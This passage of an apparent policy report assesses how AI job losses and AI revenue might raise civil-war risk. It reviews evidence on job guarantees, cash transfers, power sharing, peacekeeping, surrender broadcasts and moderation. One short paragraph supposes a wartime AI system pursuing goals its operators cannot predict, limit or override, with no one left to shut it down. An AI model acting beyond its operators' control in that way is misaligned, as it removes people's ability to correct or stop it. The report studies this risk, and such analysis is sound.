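Kempkey and colleagues model how a small war could lead to a great-power war. They multiply the rate of smaller wars by the probabilities that great powers back opposing sides, that this escalates towards direct fighting, and that efforts to calm the crisis fail. At least six outside states already support the combatants in Sudan's civil war. Kempkey and colleagues also mention a lease for a Russian naval base there, which brings Russian and American forces close together in the Red Sea.

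The main evidence against them is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposing sides in dozens of conflicts without ever going to war with each other. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the danger was real but leaders contained it, partly because they could talk to each other and had hours to decide. Autonomous weapons could shorten that time, and AI-made disinformation could make crisis talks harder, though AI might also improve early warning. The historical record cannot settle whether the danger was real, because even if each of 50 such conflicts had nearly a 6 per cent chance of leading to a superpower war, there would still be a 5 per cent chance that none did.

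Kempkey and colleagues think more small wars would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, because wars teach skills that are hard to learn from a manual or a chatbot, such as how to use drones against an enemy who is trying to stop them. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn more. But the attacks increased before those reports, so Kempkey and colleagues do not attribute the rise to that training. They also acknowledge that fighters have so far passed on human skills, not advanced AI.

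Loss of control means an AI system pursues goals its operators cannot reliably predict, limit or override. A government that is losing a war might deploy a system before testing it properly, let it make more decisions because officials have fled or died, and have nobody left who can shut it down. Kempkey and colleagues call this their most speculative argument. Leaders at war might instead prefer weapons that behave predictably.

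Their method has important limits. They express likelihoods in words, and "likely" describes how confident they are that a risk would rise, not how much it would rise. They did not estimate the risk of great-power war from other causes, so they cannot say how much smaller wars matter by comparison. They analyse each route separately and acknowledge that they may be counting the spread of AI weapons more than once, because it affects several routes. All the routes depend on smaller states or armed groups getting highly capable AI.

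An assessor therefore cannot convert the 0.2 extra civil wars in the example into a number of great-power wars or terrorist attacks. It is still worth recording whether rival great powers already have forces or clients in the country, because a civil war there would be more likely to draw them in.

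## Choosing measures that protect incomes

If AI cuts people's incomes, a government can replace some of the lost income by providing jobs or money. In the earlier example, a severe income shock added about 0.57 percentage points to the poor state's yearly risk of civil war, and replacing the lost income might remove much of that increase. But where armed groups are active, some aid programmes have reduced violence and others have attracted it.

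### India's job guarantee

The largest test took place in India, where Maoist rebels have fought the state since 1967. In 2006 they had about 15,000 members and were active in 160 districts. That February, the government began to guarantee rural households 100 days of manual work a year at the minimum wage. The scheme started in 200 of the poorest districts, then expanded to 130 more in 2007 and to the rest of rural India in 2008. Researchers could therefore compare districts that had the scheme with those that did not yet have it.

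The guarantee acts on the opportunity-cost effect, mainly in bad years. Fetzer explains in the *Non-Technical Summary* of a 2020 study that when monsoon rainfall was 1 per cent lower, farm output fell by 0.45 per cent and participation in the scheme rose by about the same percentage. Before the scheme, dry years lowered farm wages and increased violence. They no longer had either effect once villagers could fall back on public work. Even labourers who never joined the scheme benefited, because their wages stopped falling after a poor monsoon. The Century Foundation's *Reducing Climate Shocks in India Through Social Insurance* estimates that the scheme reduced conflict by 30 to 50 per cent, starting two years after it was introduced.

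*(When) Do Antipoverty Programs Reduce Violence?* (Dasgupta, Gawande and Kapur, 2017) also found a large long-run fall in Maoist violence, but overwhelmingly in districts where local government could already run the scheme properly. *India's National Rural Employment Guarantee Scheme* (Sukhtankar, 2016), a review of the research, reports that an earlier version of that paper covered 144 districts and found that violent incidents fell by about half. Two states, Andhra Pradesh and Chhattisgarh, accounted for the whole effect.

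Khanna and Zimmermann (2017), in *Guns and Butter?*, found the opposite in the scheme's first 14 months. In the first phase, each state had a quota of places, which went to its poorest districts. Khanna and Zimmermann compared districts that narrowly made the quota with those that narrowly missed it, and estimated that the scheme led to about 368 more violent incidents and 914 more deaths in a year.

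The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The number of deaths cannot be right as a total, because the average district in the data had 0.263 deaths a month, or about 840 deaths across all 228 districts over the 14 months. The method measures the effect in districts close to the cut-off, and applying that effect to the other districts evidently exaggerates the total. Sukhtankar, who reviewed an earlier version of the paper, also points out that the effect isn't apparent in its graphs.

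Khanna and Zimmermann think violence rose at first because villagers who expected jobs from the government became more willing to tell the police where the rebels were. Police started many of the extra attacks, and most of the extra dead were Maoists. The Maoists also seem to have attacked more civilians. The violence rose before the scheme had provided much work, so higher wages can't explain it. It rose mainly in states with effective police, as one would expect if the police were acting on tips. However, Khanna and Zimmermann can't rule out that both sides were fighting for control of districts where they expected money to arrive.

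These findings can be consistent, because police with better information may kill more rebels at first and face fewer later. Fetzer and Dasgupta et al. mostly measured the later years. But their comparisons assume that violence would otherwise have followed the same trend in early and late districts. That is doubtful, since many early districts were Maoist strongholds and police intelligence was improving at the time. Better policing is a somewhat less plausible explanation for why the link between rainfall and violence disappeared, particularly since wages also became steadier.

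The scheme achieved this even though it did not provide all the work it guaranteed. Officials rationed the work even in the best-run states, and the poorest states, which needed it most, seemed least able to provide it. In 2013–14 it still employed nearly 48 million people at a cost of 0.33 per cent of GDP. When Andhra Pradesh tested biometric cards that improved payments, the incomes of registered households rose by 12.7 per cent. Only a ninth of the gain came from the scheme, and most of the rest came from higher private earnings. The scheme also led some teenagers to leave school for work. Sukhtankar cites a study in which enrolment at ages 13 to 16 fell by 2 percentage points for each year of exposure to the scheme.

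*Connecting the Red Corridor* (Vanden Eynde, Hansen-Lewis and colleagues, 2015) reports that the Maoists generally let the job scheme's work go ahead but tried to stop roads, which help the army move. They also attacked 38 phone towers in 2008 and 71 in 2011. On posters at road sites, they complained that contractors used machines while labourers had to leave the state to find work. The paper suggests that this was an attempt to win local support. It is a rare case of an armed group using automation as a grievance, though the rebellion was already decades old.

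### Aid and cash in the Philippines and Niger

Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston studied two kinds of aid in the Philippines, where the government was fighting communist and Muslim separatist rebels. One programme paid for small public works that villagers chose at public meetings. Only the poorest municipalities qualified. Those just poor enough to qualify had many more casualties than those that narrowly missed the cutoff, mostly because rebels attacked while the projects were being planned. The rebels apparently wanted to stop a programme that would have made the government more popular.

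The other programme gave cash to poor families who vaccinated their children and sent them to school. Crost, Felter and Johnston (2014), in *Conditional Cash Transfers, Civil Conflict and Insurgent Influence*, used an experiment that randomly assigned the programme among about 130 villages. In the first nine months, villages with the programme had substantially fewer conflict incidents than the others. A likely reason for the contrast is that public works give rebels a site to attack and months of warning, while cash goes directly to many separate households.

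A much larger experiment in Niger suggests that cash can attract attacks too. In *Cash and Conflict*, Premand and Rohner (2023) studied 3,891 villages. Public lotteries selected 1,190 of them between 2012 and 2018, and in each of these a woman in every eligible poor household received about 16 dollars a month for two years, roughly 11 per cent of what these households consumed.

The payments raised the yearly chance of severe violence in or near a village by 0.63 percentage points, about double the usual rate. Terrorist attacks involving foreign groups, such as Nigeria-based Boko Haram, accounted for more than half of the increase. The rise came in the second year of payments and disappeared when the payments stopped. An early survey of 3,500 households found no change in disputes involving villagers themselves.

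Premand and Rohner think foreign jihadists were probably trying to sabotage a successful government programme. They have no direct evidence that the attackers came for the money. The opportunity-cost effect had little chance to work, because $16 a month for a mother in Niger does not change what a fighter from Nigeria could earn by going home.

The increase was small in absolute terms. Multiplying 0.63 per cent by 1,190 villages and two years gives about 15 extra cases, where a case is one village with severe violence nearby in one year. The programme reached about 100,000 households and improved their diets, assets and earnings. In a second set of conflict records, the increase is not statistically significant. The result is a good reason to consider security before announcing where payments will go, but it would not justify stopping them.

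Cash programmes don't always reduce violence, even when families have to meet conditions to get the money. Premand and Rohner also cite a study of Colombia in which killings rose after a conditional cash programme. Who the rebels are, and whether they see the programme as a threat, probably matters more than the conditions.

### Former fighters in Liberia and laid-off workers in Brazil

Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan tested a programme aimed at likely recruits. Their experiment involved more than 1,000 Liberian men, many of them former fighters, who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. Some received farm training, counselling and a package of tools and supplies. Fourteen months after the programme, these men spent about a fifth less time on illegal work than the others. They also showed less interest in recruiters' offers when war broke out in neighbouring Ivory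 Coast.

The men who cut back most had not received their supplies and were still expecting cash instead. A man who is due money next month may lose it if he leaves to fight, but he can take a skill or a past payment with him. This fits the early months of the Indian scheme, when villagers apparently changed sides because of jobs they did not yet have. Training alone seemed to do little in Liberia, which is a warning for governments that plan to respond to AI job losses mainly with courses.

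The best evidence on people who lose ordinary jobs concerns crime. Diogo Britto, Paolo Pinotti and Breno Sampaio matched Brazilian employment records with criminal court cases and found that workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs became 23 per cent more likely to commit a crime. The researchers then compared workers who narrowly qualified for unemployment insurance with workers who narrowly missed out, and found that the benefits completely offset the increase. But the protection ended when the benefits did, after three to five months. If AI has removed an occupation for good, a few months of benefits may only postpone the problem.

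### Room in the budget

A government can replace lost income only if it has money when the shock comes. Leepipatpiboon, Castrovillari and Mineyama (2023) examined 133 low- and middle-income countries over 30 years in *Macroeconomic Shocks and Conflict*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. They measured how much each country lost when its commodity exports became cheaper or its imports more expensive. A loss of 1 per cent of GDP led to 0.05 more deadly incidents per million people the following year, an increase of 1.6 per cent over the average. In poorer countries the effect peaked at about 0.10 incidents.

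In the severe case, the Philippines would lose 2.1 per cent of GDP. If losing call-centre work had the same effect as a fall in commodity prices, this would mean about 24 more deadly incidents in a year (2.1 × 0.10 × 115 million people), counting any incident with at least one death.

The losses prolonged existing conflicts but did not lead new pairs of opponents to start fighting. This supports the suspicion that falling incomes mostly make small wars worse, and is compatible with Ciccone's result, in which such escalations count as new civil wars.

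Violence rose considerably more in the quarter of countries with the highest external debt. Many poor governments rely on foreign money to fund their budgets, and lenders may refuse a government that already owes too much. The estimate is imprecise, and Leepipatpiboon and colleagues acknowledge that past wars may have caused some of the financial weakness. The result is still some reason to check a country's foreign debt along with its unemployment benefits, because legal entitlements are of little use if the government cannot fund them in a slump.

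Cutting spending in response to a shock risks increasing unrest. Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth studied budget cuts in Europe between 1919 and 2008, counting demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassinations and attempted revolutions. They found that unrest rose when governments cut spending. Years with the largest cuts had about twice as much unrest as years when spending grew. Recessions did not explain the pattern, and tax increases had little effect. The unrest was mostly protests in countries that never came close to civil war. Still, if a government loses payroll tax revenue to automation, raising other taxes seems safer than cutting the benefits that people are starting to need.

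### Wage insurance, basic income and shared AI revenue

The Indian scheme protected people best because they turned to it when other work disappeared. Payments are also safer if rebels cannot easily seize or block them, and no scheme helps if officials cannot deliver it. Current proposals for AI-related job loss differ widely on all these points.

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a laid-off worker takes a lower-paid job. A call-centre worker who earned 20 dollars a day and now earns 10 in a shop might receive another 5. In the United States, one such programme covered half the gap for up to two years for workers over 50 who had lost jobs to imports. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that the programme got people back to work sooner and roughly paid for itself.

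This measure would suit an experienced office worker in a rich country, but it offers nothing to a graduate who never got a first job. In poorer countries, it would also miss the people whom a militia's wage might tempt, such as a motorcycle-taxi driver whose passengers used to work at the call centre. He would not qualify because he has no employer and no payslip to prove what he earned.

A programme that covered only losses caused by AI would be even worse, because officials would have to decide why each person lost their job. Economists cannot agree on which job losses AI has caused, even with millions of payroll records. It is simpler to support anyone whose income has fallen.

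A job guarantee does not require applicants to prove they are eligible, because people with better options will not apply to dig irrigation channels at the minimum wage. It would reach the driver if it operated in towns as well as villages. Few displaced accountants would want the work, but they also have little reason to join a militia for the money. The guarantee mainly needs to give the poorest people affected other work, as the mills did near some Swing parishes.

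A basic income goes to everyone, so it reaches both the driver and the graduate. But it pays the same in good years and bad, which makes it expensive for the protection it gives. The table compares rough yearly costs in the Philippines. The benefit levels are assumptions, and the call-centre figures use the job losses from the earlier moderate and severe cases.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of GDP |
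| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 dollars for each of 252,000 lost call-centre jobs | 0.8 billion dollars | 0.2% |
| 3,000 dollars for each of 968,000 lost call-centre jobs | 2.9 billion dollars | 0.6% |
| A job guarantee costing the same share of GDP as India's | 1.6 billion dollars | 0.3% |
| 300 dollars for each of about 75 million adults | 22.5 billion dollars | 4.6% |

The basic income costs nearly eight times as much as the benefit does in the severe case but pays each person a tenth as much. A government could reduce the cost by making small regular payments and raising them automatically when, for example, outsourcing revenue falls sharply. People would already be on the payment list when the shock came.

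Shared AI revenue can fund such measures or go directly to people as income. In 2021 Sam Altman proposed that large American companies hand over shares worth 2.5 per cent of their value each year, and that land be taxed too. A fund would distribute the proceeds to every adult citizen. Under another proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI firms would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits.

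Sharing revenue equally could weaken the prize effect. In the earlier example of a state with weak institutions, an extra 40 dollars a head in AI revenue doubled the value of control to 128 dollars a person. If a fund paid that 40 dollars directly to every citizen, the value of control would stay at 64 dollars a person. This works only if a new ruler cannot seize the fund or remove a rival group from the list of recipients, but weak institutions fail to prevent either. Holding the fund abroad and paying people by phone would make seizure harder, although an armed group could still extort money from the recipients.

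### Is it worth the cost?

If a measure halved the effect of a severe income shock in the poor state, it would cut the extra yearly risk of civil war from 0.57 to about 0.29 percentage points. Rohner and Thoenig (2021), in *The Elusive Peace Dividend of Development Policy*, cite an estimate that the average civil war permanently reduces a country's output by 18 per cent. On that estimate, the lower risk would save an expected 0.05 per cent of GDP a year, or about 1 per cent of one year's GDP over twenty years. The twenty-year saving is three times the yearly cost of India's job guarantee, without counting lives saved.

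If such a shock came only one year in five, the average saving from a lower risk of war would be 0.2 per cent of GDP, slightly less than the guarantee costs. If income shocks do not start civil wars, as Bazzi and Blattman found, there is no such saving. In the rich democracy, the same calculation gives a saving of about 0.05 per cent of GDP even in a year when the shock occurs. Rich countries therefore have to justify income support mainly by the hardship it prevents.

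Rohner and Thoenig also warn that anti-poverty policies can backfire badly if they ignore the conflict around them, and recommend combining such policies with political reforms. For example, a job scheme that hires only from the president's ethnic group could give an excluded group more reason to rebel even as it reduced poverty.

### Who would pay where there are no AI firms

Altman's plan would pay Americans, so a worker in Manila who lost their job to an American company's AI model would receive nothing. The Philippine government cannot tax that company's shares.

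The Philippines can tax what Filipinos buy, and since 2025 it has charged 12 per cent value-added tax on digital services from foreign companies. Taxable purchases of foreign AI would have to reach about 6.3 billion dollars a year to cover the 0.8 billion dollars in the moderate case. The tax applies only to buyers in the Philippines. If a bank in Ohio replaces a Manila call centre with AI, the Philippines collects no tax because the bank buys the AI in the United States.

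A country in this position could save while the threatened industry is still growing. A levy of 1 per cent on the Philippine outsourcing industry's revenue would raise about 400 million dollars a year. Five years of saving would build a fund of 2 billion dollars, enough to pay the benefits in the moderate case for more than two and a half years. The levy might drive some clients away sooner, so it would have to stay small. Paying down foreign debt would also help, because it would make it easier to borrow later.

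The poorest countries have less to save, so the money would mostly have to come from abroad. One precedent is STABEX, a European fund that from 1975 to 2000 compensated African, Caribbean and Pacific countries when their earnings from crops such as coffee and cocoa fell. Its payments often arrived too late to help during the slump. A similar fund for AI could pay out automatically when a country's service exports dropped by a set amount, without requiring proof that AI was the cause. Rich countries or AI companies would have to agree to fund it before they knew how large the losses would be, and so far none has.

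## Choosing measures for political institutions and information

A job guarantee can replace lost wages, but it does not give an excluded minority a share of power or stop a ruler from building a private army. Political measures have seldom been tested as well as India's job scheme, partly because no government assigns cabinet seats at random.

### Sharing power with excluded groups

Groups excluded from government are about three times as likely to rebel as included groups. Letting them in might reduce that risk, but perhaps by less than the full difference, because the figure compares different groups, and governments may mostly let in those they have little reason to fear.

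Cederman, Gleditsch and Wucherpfennig (2016), in *Predicting the Decline of Ethnic Civil War*, come closer to a fair test by following groups whose access to power changed. Among groups that had been excluded from power, they compare those that gained a share of it after 1993 with those that remained excluded. If a government later excluded a group again, they do not count those years as inclusion.

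Cederman and colleagues found that groups that gained a share of power were significantly less likely to start an armed conflict. Ending active discrimination was also associated with less conflict, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Regional self-government had no clear effect. The researchers call their design quasi-experimental because governments chose which groups to include.

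Including an excluded group in government might lower the yearly risk of civil war by roughly 0.11 to 0.22 percentage points. Conflict began in 0.66 per cent of the years in which a group was excluded. If inclusion cut that rate to a third, the yearly risk of armed conflict would fall by 0.44 points for each such group, and the risk of civil war by about half as much. The lower estimate assumes that half of the difference between excluded and included groups only reflects which groups governments choose to let in. Both estimates are well below the 0.57 points that a severe income shock might add in the poor state, but the reduction would continue every year for as long as the group kept its share of power.

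Many power-sharing deals come only after fighting has started, in countries already in danger, so the violence that often follows does not show that the deals are useless. *Building bridges to peace* (Mueller and Rauh, 2024) accounts for this by comparing countries that signed deals with countries that had the same forecast risk of conflict and signed none. An earlier version of the study, which covered 440 agreements, found that violence became 8 per cent less frequent and 18 per cent less intense in the short term. Violence fell on average even though, as Mueller and Rauh acknowledge, the parties agreed to many of these deals in bad faith.

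Researchers still disagree about whether formal rules prevent large-scale violence. *Power Sharing* separates formal rules from what rulers do, and AI could widen the gap between the two. For example, a deal that gives a minority three ministries shares less power than it seems to if the president alone controls the software that runs the police.

Roessler's work on African coups shows that inclusion also carries a risk, since a rival inside the government is better placed to seize it. The danger is greatest when each partner has loyal troops, because a coup attempt can then turn into a war. Merging rival forces quickly can also be dangerous. Sudan's war began after a dispute over such a merger, which would have left one commander much weaker. It is safer never to create a second force, and the same presumably applies to a drone force that answers only to the president's office.

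### UN peacekeeping

UN peacekeepers nearly always arrive after fighting has begun. Cederman and colleagues know of only one mission sent in advance to a country at high risk, in Macedonia in the 1990s. Peacekeeping therefore does little to prevent wars from starting. It could still help a good deal if AI lowers incomes, because falling incomes seem to turn small conflicts into large ones more often than they start new ones.

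*Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations* (Hegre, Hultman and Nygård, 2019) estimates how peacekeepers change a country's chances of moving between peace, minor conflict and major conflict from one year to the next, then simulates the years 2001 to 2013 under different UN policies. A mission that reduces fighting in one year also lowers the chance of war in the next year and in neighbouring countries. The simulation includes these benefits as they build up, while studies that look at one effect at a time miss them.

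According to the summary by Hegre and colleagues, if the UN had stopped all peacekeeping in 2001, three or four more countries would have been in major conflict in 2013, in addition to the six that were. If the UN had spent 200 billion dollars on missions with strong mandates, it could have cut major conflict by up to two-thirds compared with no peacekeeping, and saved 150,000 lives.

That comes to about $1.3 million per battle death avoided. Hegre and colleagues call peacekeeping clearly cost-effective, which is less obvious from battle deaths alone but believable once the calculation includes deaths from hunger and disease and the economic damage of war.

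The simulation is only as good as the estimates behind it, and the UN does not choose its missions at random. A simple comparison understates how effective peacekeepers are if the UN goes to the hardest wars, and overstates it if the UN goes where both sides are already tired of fighting. Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) reviewed many studies in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* and found a remarkably strong link between peacekeepers and peace, "notwithstanding a number of well-known problems".

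The ambitious scenario assumes strong missions in most armed conflicts, a weakness that better statistics would not remove. The major conflicts in 2013 included those in Syria, Iraq and Pakistan. Peacekeepers need the consent of the parties and the approval of the Security Council, where any of five great powers can block a mission. Results from Sierra Leone may be a poor guide to a war in which those powers back opposing sides.

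Peacekeeping is shrinking. International peace operations of all kinds had 78,633 personnel at the end of 2025, about half as many as in 2016 and the fewest since at least 2000 (Pfeifer Cruz and van der Lijn, 2026, *Developments and Trends in Multilateral Peace Operations, 2025*). UN missions began their budget year in July 2025 $2 billion short because members had paid late or not at all, so the UN cut the missions' spending by 15 per cent and their soldiers and police by about 25 per cent. The mission in Lebanon is due to end on 31 December 2026.

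The General Assembly approved 5.1 billion dollars for peacekeeping for the year from July 2026, as *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026) reports. The budget in 2016 was 7.9 billion, and the ambitious scenario would need about 17 billion a year. The UN may also receive less than the approved budget. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) describes an old rule that made the UN credit members with unspent money, including money they had never paid in. The Assembly has changed the rule for a four-year trial, but the UN's controller says the only real fix is for members to pay in full. The United States was on course to end 2026 about 1.8 billion dollars in arrears.

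An assessor should therefore not assume that peacekeepers will come. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has proposed lighter, more mobile missions that use technology to counter drones and disinformation, according to Global Issues' *UN peace operations work to create, preserve peace* (2026). These would be cheaper, but it is unclear whether they would work as well as the large missions in the studies.

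### Radio messages that brought rebels home

Radio helped draw people into the Rwandan genocide, but it has also helped persuade fighters elsewhere in the region to leave a war. The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) formed in northern Uganda in the late 1980s and later spread into neighbouring countries. It kidnapped many of its fighters as children. Uganda offered them an amnesty in 2000, but many were afraid to go home. Local stations therefore began to broadcast appeals from parents and former fighters, and instructions on where to surrender.

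*The Reach of Radio* (Armand, Atwell and Gomes, 2020) measured the effects of these broadcasts as they expanded between 2008 and 2015. Like Yanagizawa-Drott's study of Rwanda, it used differences in radio reception caused by hills. It also compared each small area before and after a station began its appeals, which was not possible in the Rwandan study.

The programme led to about 1,151 fewer deaths and accounted for 297 of the 2,073 people who returned, or one in seven, according to the American Economic Association's *Rebel radio* (2020). An extra 20 minutes of messages a day reduced attacks on civilians and clashes with security forces by only 1 per cent. More messaging may have a much larger effect. In a 2018 draft, Armand and colleagues found that a little messaging had a negligible effect, while more than an hour a day cut deaths by almost 15 per cent. The draft also put the deaths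 avoided at more than 2,200, about twice the published figure, so the totals are sensitive to the method.

The broadcasts had one bad side effect. As the LRA lost people, those who stayed looted more, apparently to survive.

The messages also worked better when cotton prices were high, but worse when groundnut prices were high. The researchers could not establish why, but one plausible explanation for the cotton result is that fighters are easier to persuade to come home when they can earn a living there. If AI eliminated the jobs that former fighters might take, the same broadcasts would probably bring fewer of them back.

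Messages to other rebels may well achieve less. Many LRA fighters never chose to join, and volunteers who believe in their cause are harder to persuade. Ross's *Can Radios Stop the Lord's Resistance Army in Congo?* cites a staff member of Invisible Children, a charity that supported the broadcasts, as saying that fighters rarely defect unless they are under military pressure.

AI could translate appeals to fighters into more languages at little cost. It could also clone a mother's voice, but that would be a serious mistake because the appeals depend on trust, and once fighters had heard one fake, they would have reason to doubt the real ones.

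### Removing posts, changing feeds and shutting down the internet

From 2018, a German law required large social media companies to delete plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint or risk fines of up to 50 million euros. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz compared towns with more and fewer far-right Facebook users before and after the law. The law reduced hate crimes against refugees by about 1 per cent for each additional standard deviation of far-right Facebook use. It therefore affected violence and not just opinion, but the effect was small, and Germany had no armed group waiting to act on the posts.

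The law also relied on German courts to decide what was illegal. A government that controls its courts could use the same rule to delete criticism. That would give excluded groups another grievance if they lost their lawful ways to complain.

Companies can also leave posts up but show them to fewer people. Before the 2024 American election, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues gave about 1,250 users of X a browser extension that rearranged their feeds for ten days. When it moved down posts expressing hatred of opponents or contempt for democracy, users' feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale. When it moved such posts up, feelings cooled by a similar amount.

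Not every change to a feed reduces hostility. During the 2020 election, researchers working with Facebook's owner, Meta, cut the content users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable change in hostility. The kind of post seems to matter more than whether it comes from the user's own side. Making Americans dislike their opponents less has also not clearly reduced their support for violence, so a two-point change is weak grounds for lowering an estimate of conflict.

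Shutting down the internet is the crudest measure. The German internet outages appear to give it some support, but Jan Rydzak studied Indian protests in 2016 and found that shutdowns were linked to more violent protest, while their effect on peaceful demonstrations was unclear. Rydzak argues that a riot needs much less communication than a peaceful march, whose organisers have to agree on a route and restrain hotheads.

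Indian officials order shutdowns where they expect trouble, so some of the extra violence might have happened anyway. But the German outages were accidents that interrupted scattered hate crimes, while an official shutdown during a protest silences organisers and signals that the government is afraid. It also stops people from phoning for help, checking rumours or giving the kind of tips that seem to have reduced attacks in Iraq. An assessor should treat a planned shutdown as a reason to raise the estimated risk, at least until there is better evidence in its favour.

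### Acting on forecasts

Forecasts help prevent conflict only if somebody acts on them, and most warnings will be false. But waiting for certainty is also expensive. *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024) sets out the costs for a country with as many people as Pakistan. Strengthening institutions while the risk is still low might cost 164 million dollars a quarter. Once there is intense violence, a response that might include ceasefire negotiations and a massive peacekeeping force could cost 9.45 billion dollars a quarter. The study is an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper and gives its authors' views, not the fund's.

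Mueller and colleagues sort countries into twelve stages, from stable peace to intense violence, and calculate how often they move between stages. A very safe country has a 97 per cent chance of still being very safe three months later. A country in intense violence almost never returns straight to safety and usually spends years at high risk first, so preventing a war may also prevent later ones.

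They then assume that a policy is 10 per cent effective at making moves towards conflict less likely and moves towards peace more likely. The policy costs 3 dollars per person a year, plus an amount that rises with the expected number of deaths. The benefits are the economic losses, deaths, refugees and emergency aid avoided, with each life valued at 900,000 dollars. Each dollar spent on prevention returns 26 to 75 dollars in countries without recent violence, and up to 103 dollars where violence is recent. A dollar spent during intense violence returns 27 dollars.

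These returns come from a simulation and depend heavily on the assumed effectiveness of prevention, as a simpler calculation shows. In the earlier forecasting example, a country that the model flagged had about a 7.5 per cent chance of a new conflict. Suppose that each such conflict would become a civil war costing 18 per cent of output a year for twenty years, and that a year of prevention stops one in ten. The expected saving is 2.7 per cent of one year's GDP (0.075 × 0.1 × 0.18 × 20). In a country with an income of 1,000 dollars per head, the programme's cost of 3 dollars per person is 0.3 per cent of GDP, so each dollar returns 9. That figure already accounts for false alarms. If prevention stops only one war in a hundred, each dollar returns 90 cents.

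Some evidence suggests that a tenth is realistic. Mueller and colleagues find that when a government's budget turned out much stronger than forecast, conflict deaths fell by about 9 per cent, compared with countries that had faced a similar risk. But if donors paid for an improvement of that size, it would cost about 10 dollars per person in Chad and 100 in Libya, far more than 3 dollars. They argue that the money would do other good as well. They also find that spending cuts were followed by higher conflict risk, so raising revenue is a safer way to strengthen a budget.

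A false alarm can do harm that does not appear in any budget. Fear of violence is enough to put off investors, and a ruler may use a warning as an excuse to arrest opponents. The best responses are therefore those worth having even if the warning proves wrong, such as an election monitor whom both sides trust or a job scheme that is ready to expand. Sending troops into a minority's home region because a model predicts violence there is a much worse response.

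Most warnings about AI and civil war would concern countries with no recent violence, where forecasts are least reliable. There is a strong case for cheap, harmless measures in these countries but a very weak one for drastic measures.

### AI for mediation and public deliberation

Mathen and Sharma (2025), in *Re-Programming Peace*, describe how AI could help peacemakers forecast violence, analyse a conflict and bring more people into negotiations. They also warn of biased data, surveillance, too much reliance on software and powerful parties using the tools for their own ends. These tools have not yet been shown to reduce violence by the standard applied to job schemes and surrender broadcasts.

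In the best experiment, a 2024 British study by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, small groups of people wrote down their views on political questions. An AI system then drafted a statement that the whole group might accept and revised it after criticism. People preferred the AI's statements to those of a participant acting as mediator 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. But the participants were strangers discussing public policy, not armed groups whose members had lost relatives in the fighting.

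Bargaining theory suggests that such a tool might help when war looms because each side misjudges what the other would accept. Software that gathers the views of thousands of supporters could reveal a deal that negotiators had missed. UN mediators have already used software to consult hundreds of Libyans and Yemenis at a time. The tool would help much less where the obstacle is that nobody trusts the government to keep its word, because an AI system cannot enforce the promises it drafts.

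People who speak frankly to such a system also take a risk, because a record of which villagers would accept a compromise would be very useful to secret police. Mediators should collect as little personal information as they can and keep it from both sides.

### Matching measures to channels

The table lists the best-supported measure for each channel. The ratings are judgements about whether a measure reduces political violence of any kind. In every row, there is weaker evidence about whether the measure prevents civil wars from starting. Two rows cover conditions that AI could worsen without being their main cause.

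| Channel or condition | Best-supported measure | Strength of evidence | How it could backfire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost income | A job guarantee that expands in a slump | Moderate, and best where officials can run it | Rebels attack the programme or the villagers who support it |
| AI wealth and the state | Equal payments to all citizens from shared AI revenue | Weak, mostly theory | A new ruler seizes the fund or strikes rivals off the list |
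| Rivals who command soldiers | A single chain of command, including for autonomous weapons | Weak, since nobody has tested the remedy | A hurried merger gives the weaker commander a reason to fight now |
| Exclusion from power | A real share of executive power | Moderate | A partner with loyal troops stages a coup |
| Propaganda and rumour | Removal of illegal incitement, with independent courts | Moderate for hate crime, very weak for war | The government deletes its critics' posts or shuts down the internet |
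| Recruitment by an existing armed group | Truthful surrender messages with an amnesty | Moderate, from one unusual rebel group | Remaining fighters loot more, or a faked appeal destroys trust |
| Protest and sabotage | Prosecuting attackers while protecting lawful protest | Weak to moderate | Police treat peaceful opponents of AI as extremists, and some conclude that lawful protest is pointless |
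| A war already under way | Peacekeepers with a strong mandate | Fairly strong, but missions go to chosen places | Money runs out and the mission leaves before the peace is secure |
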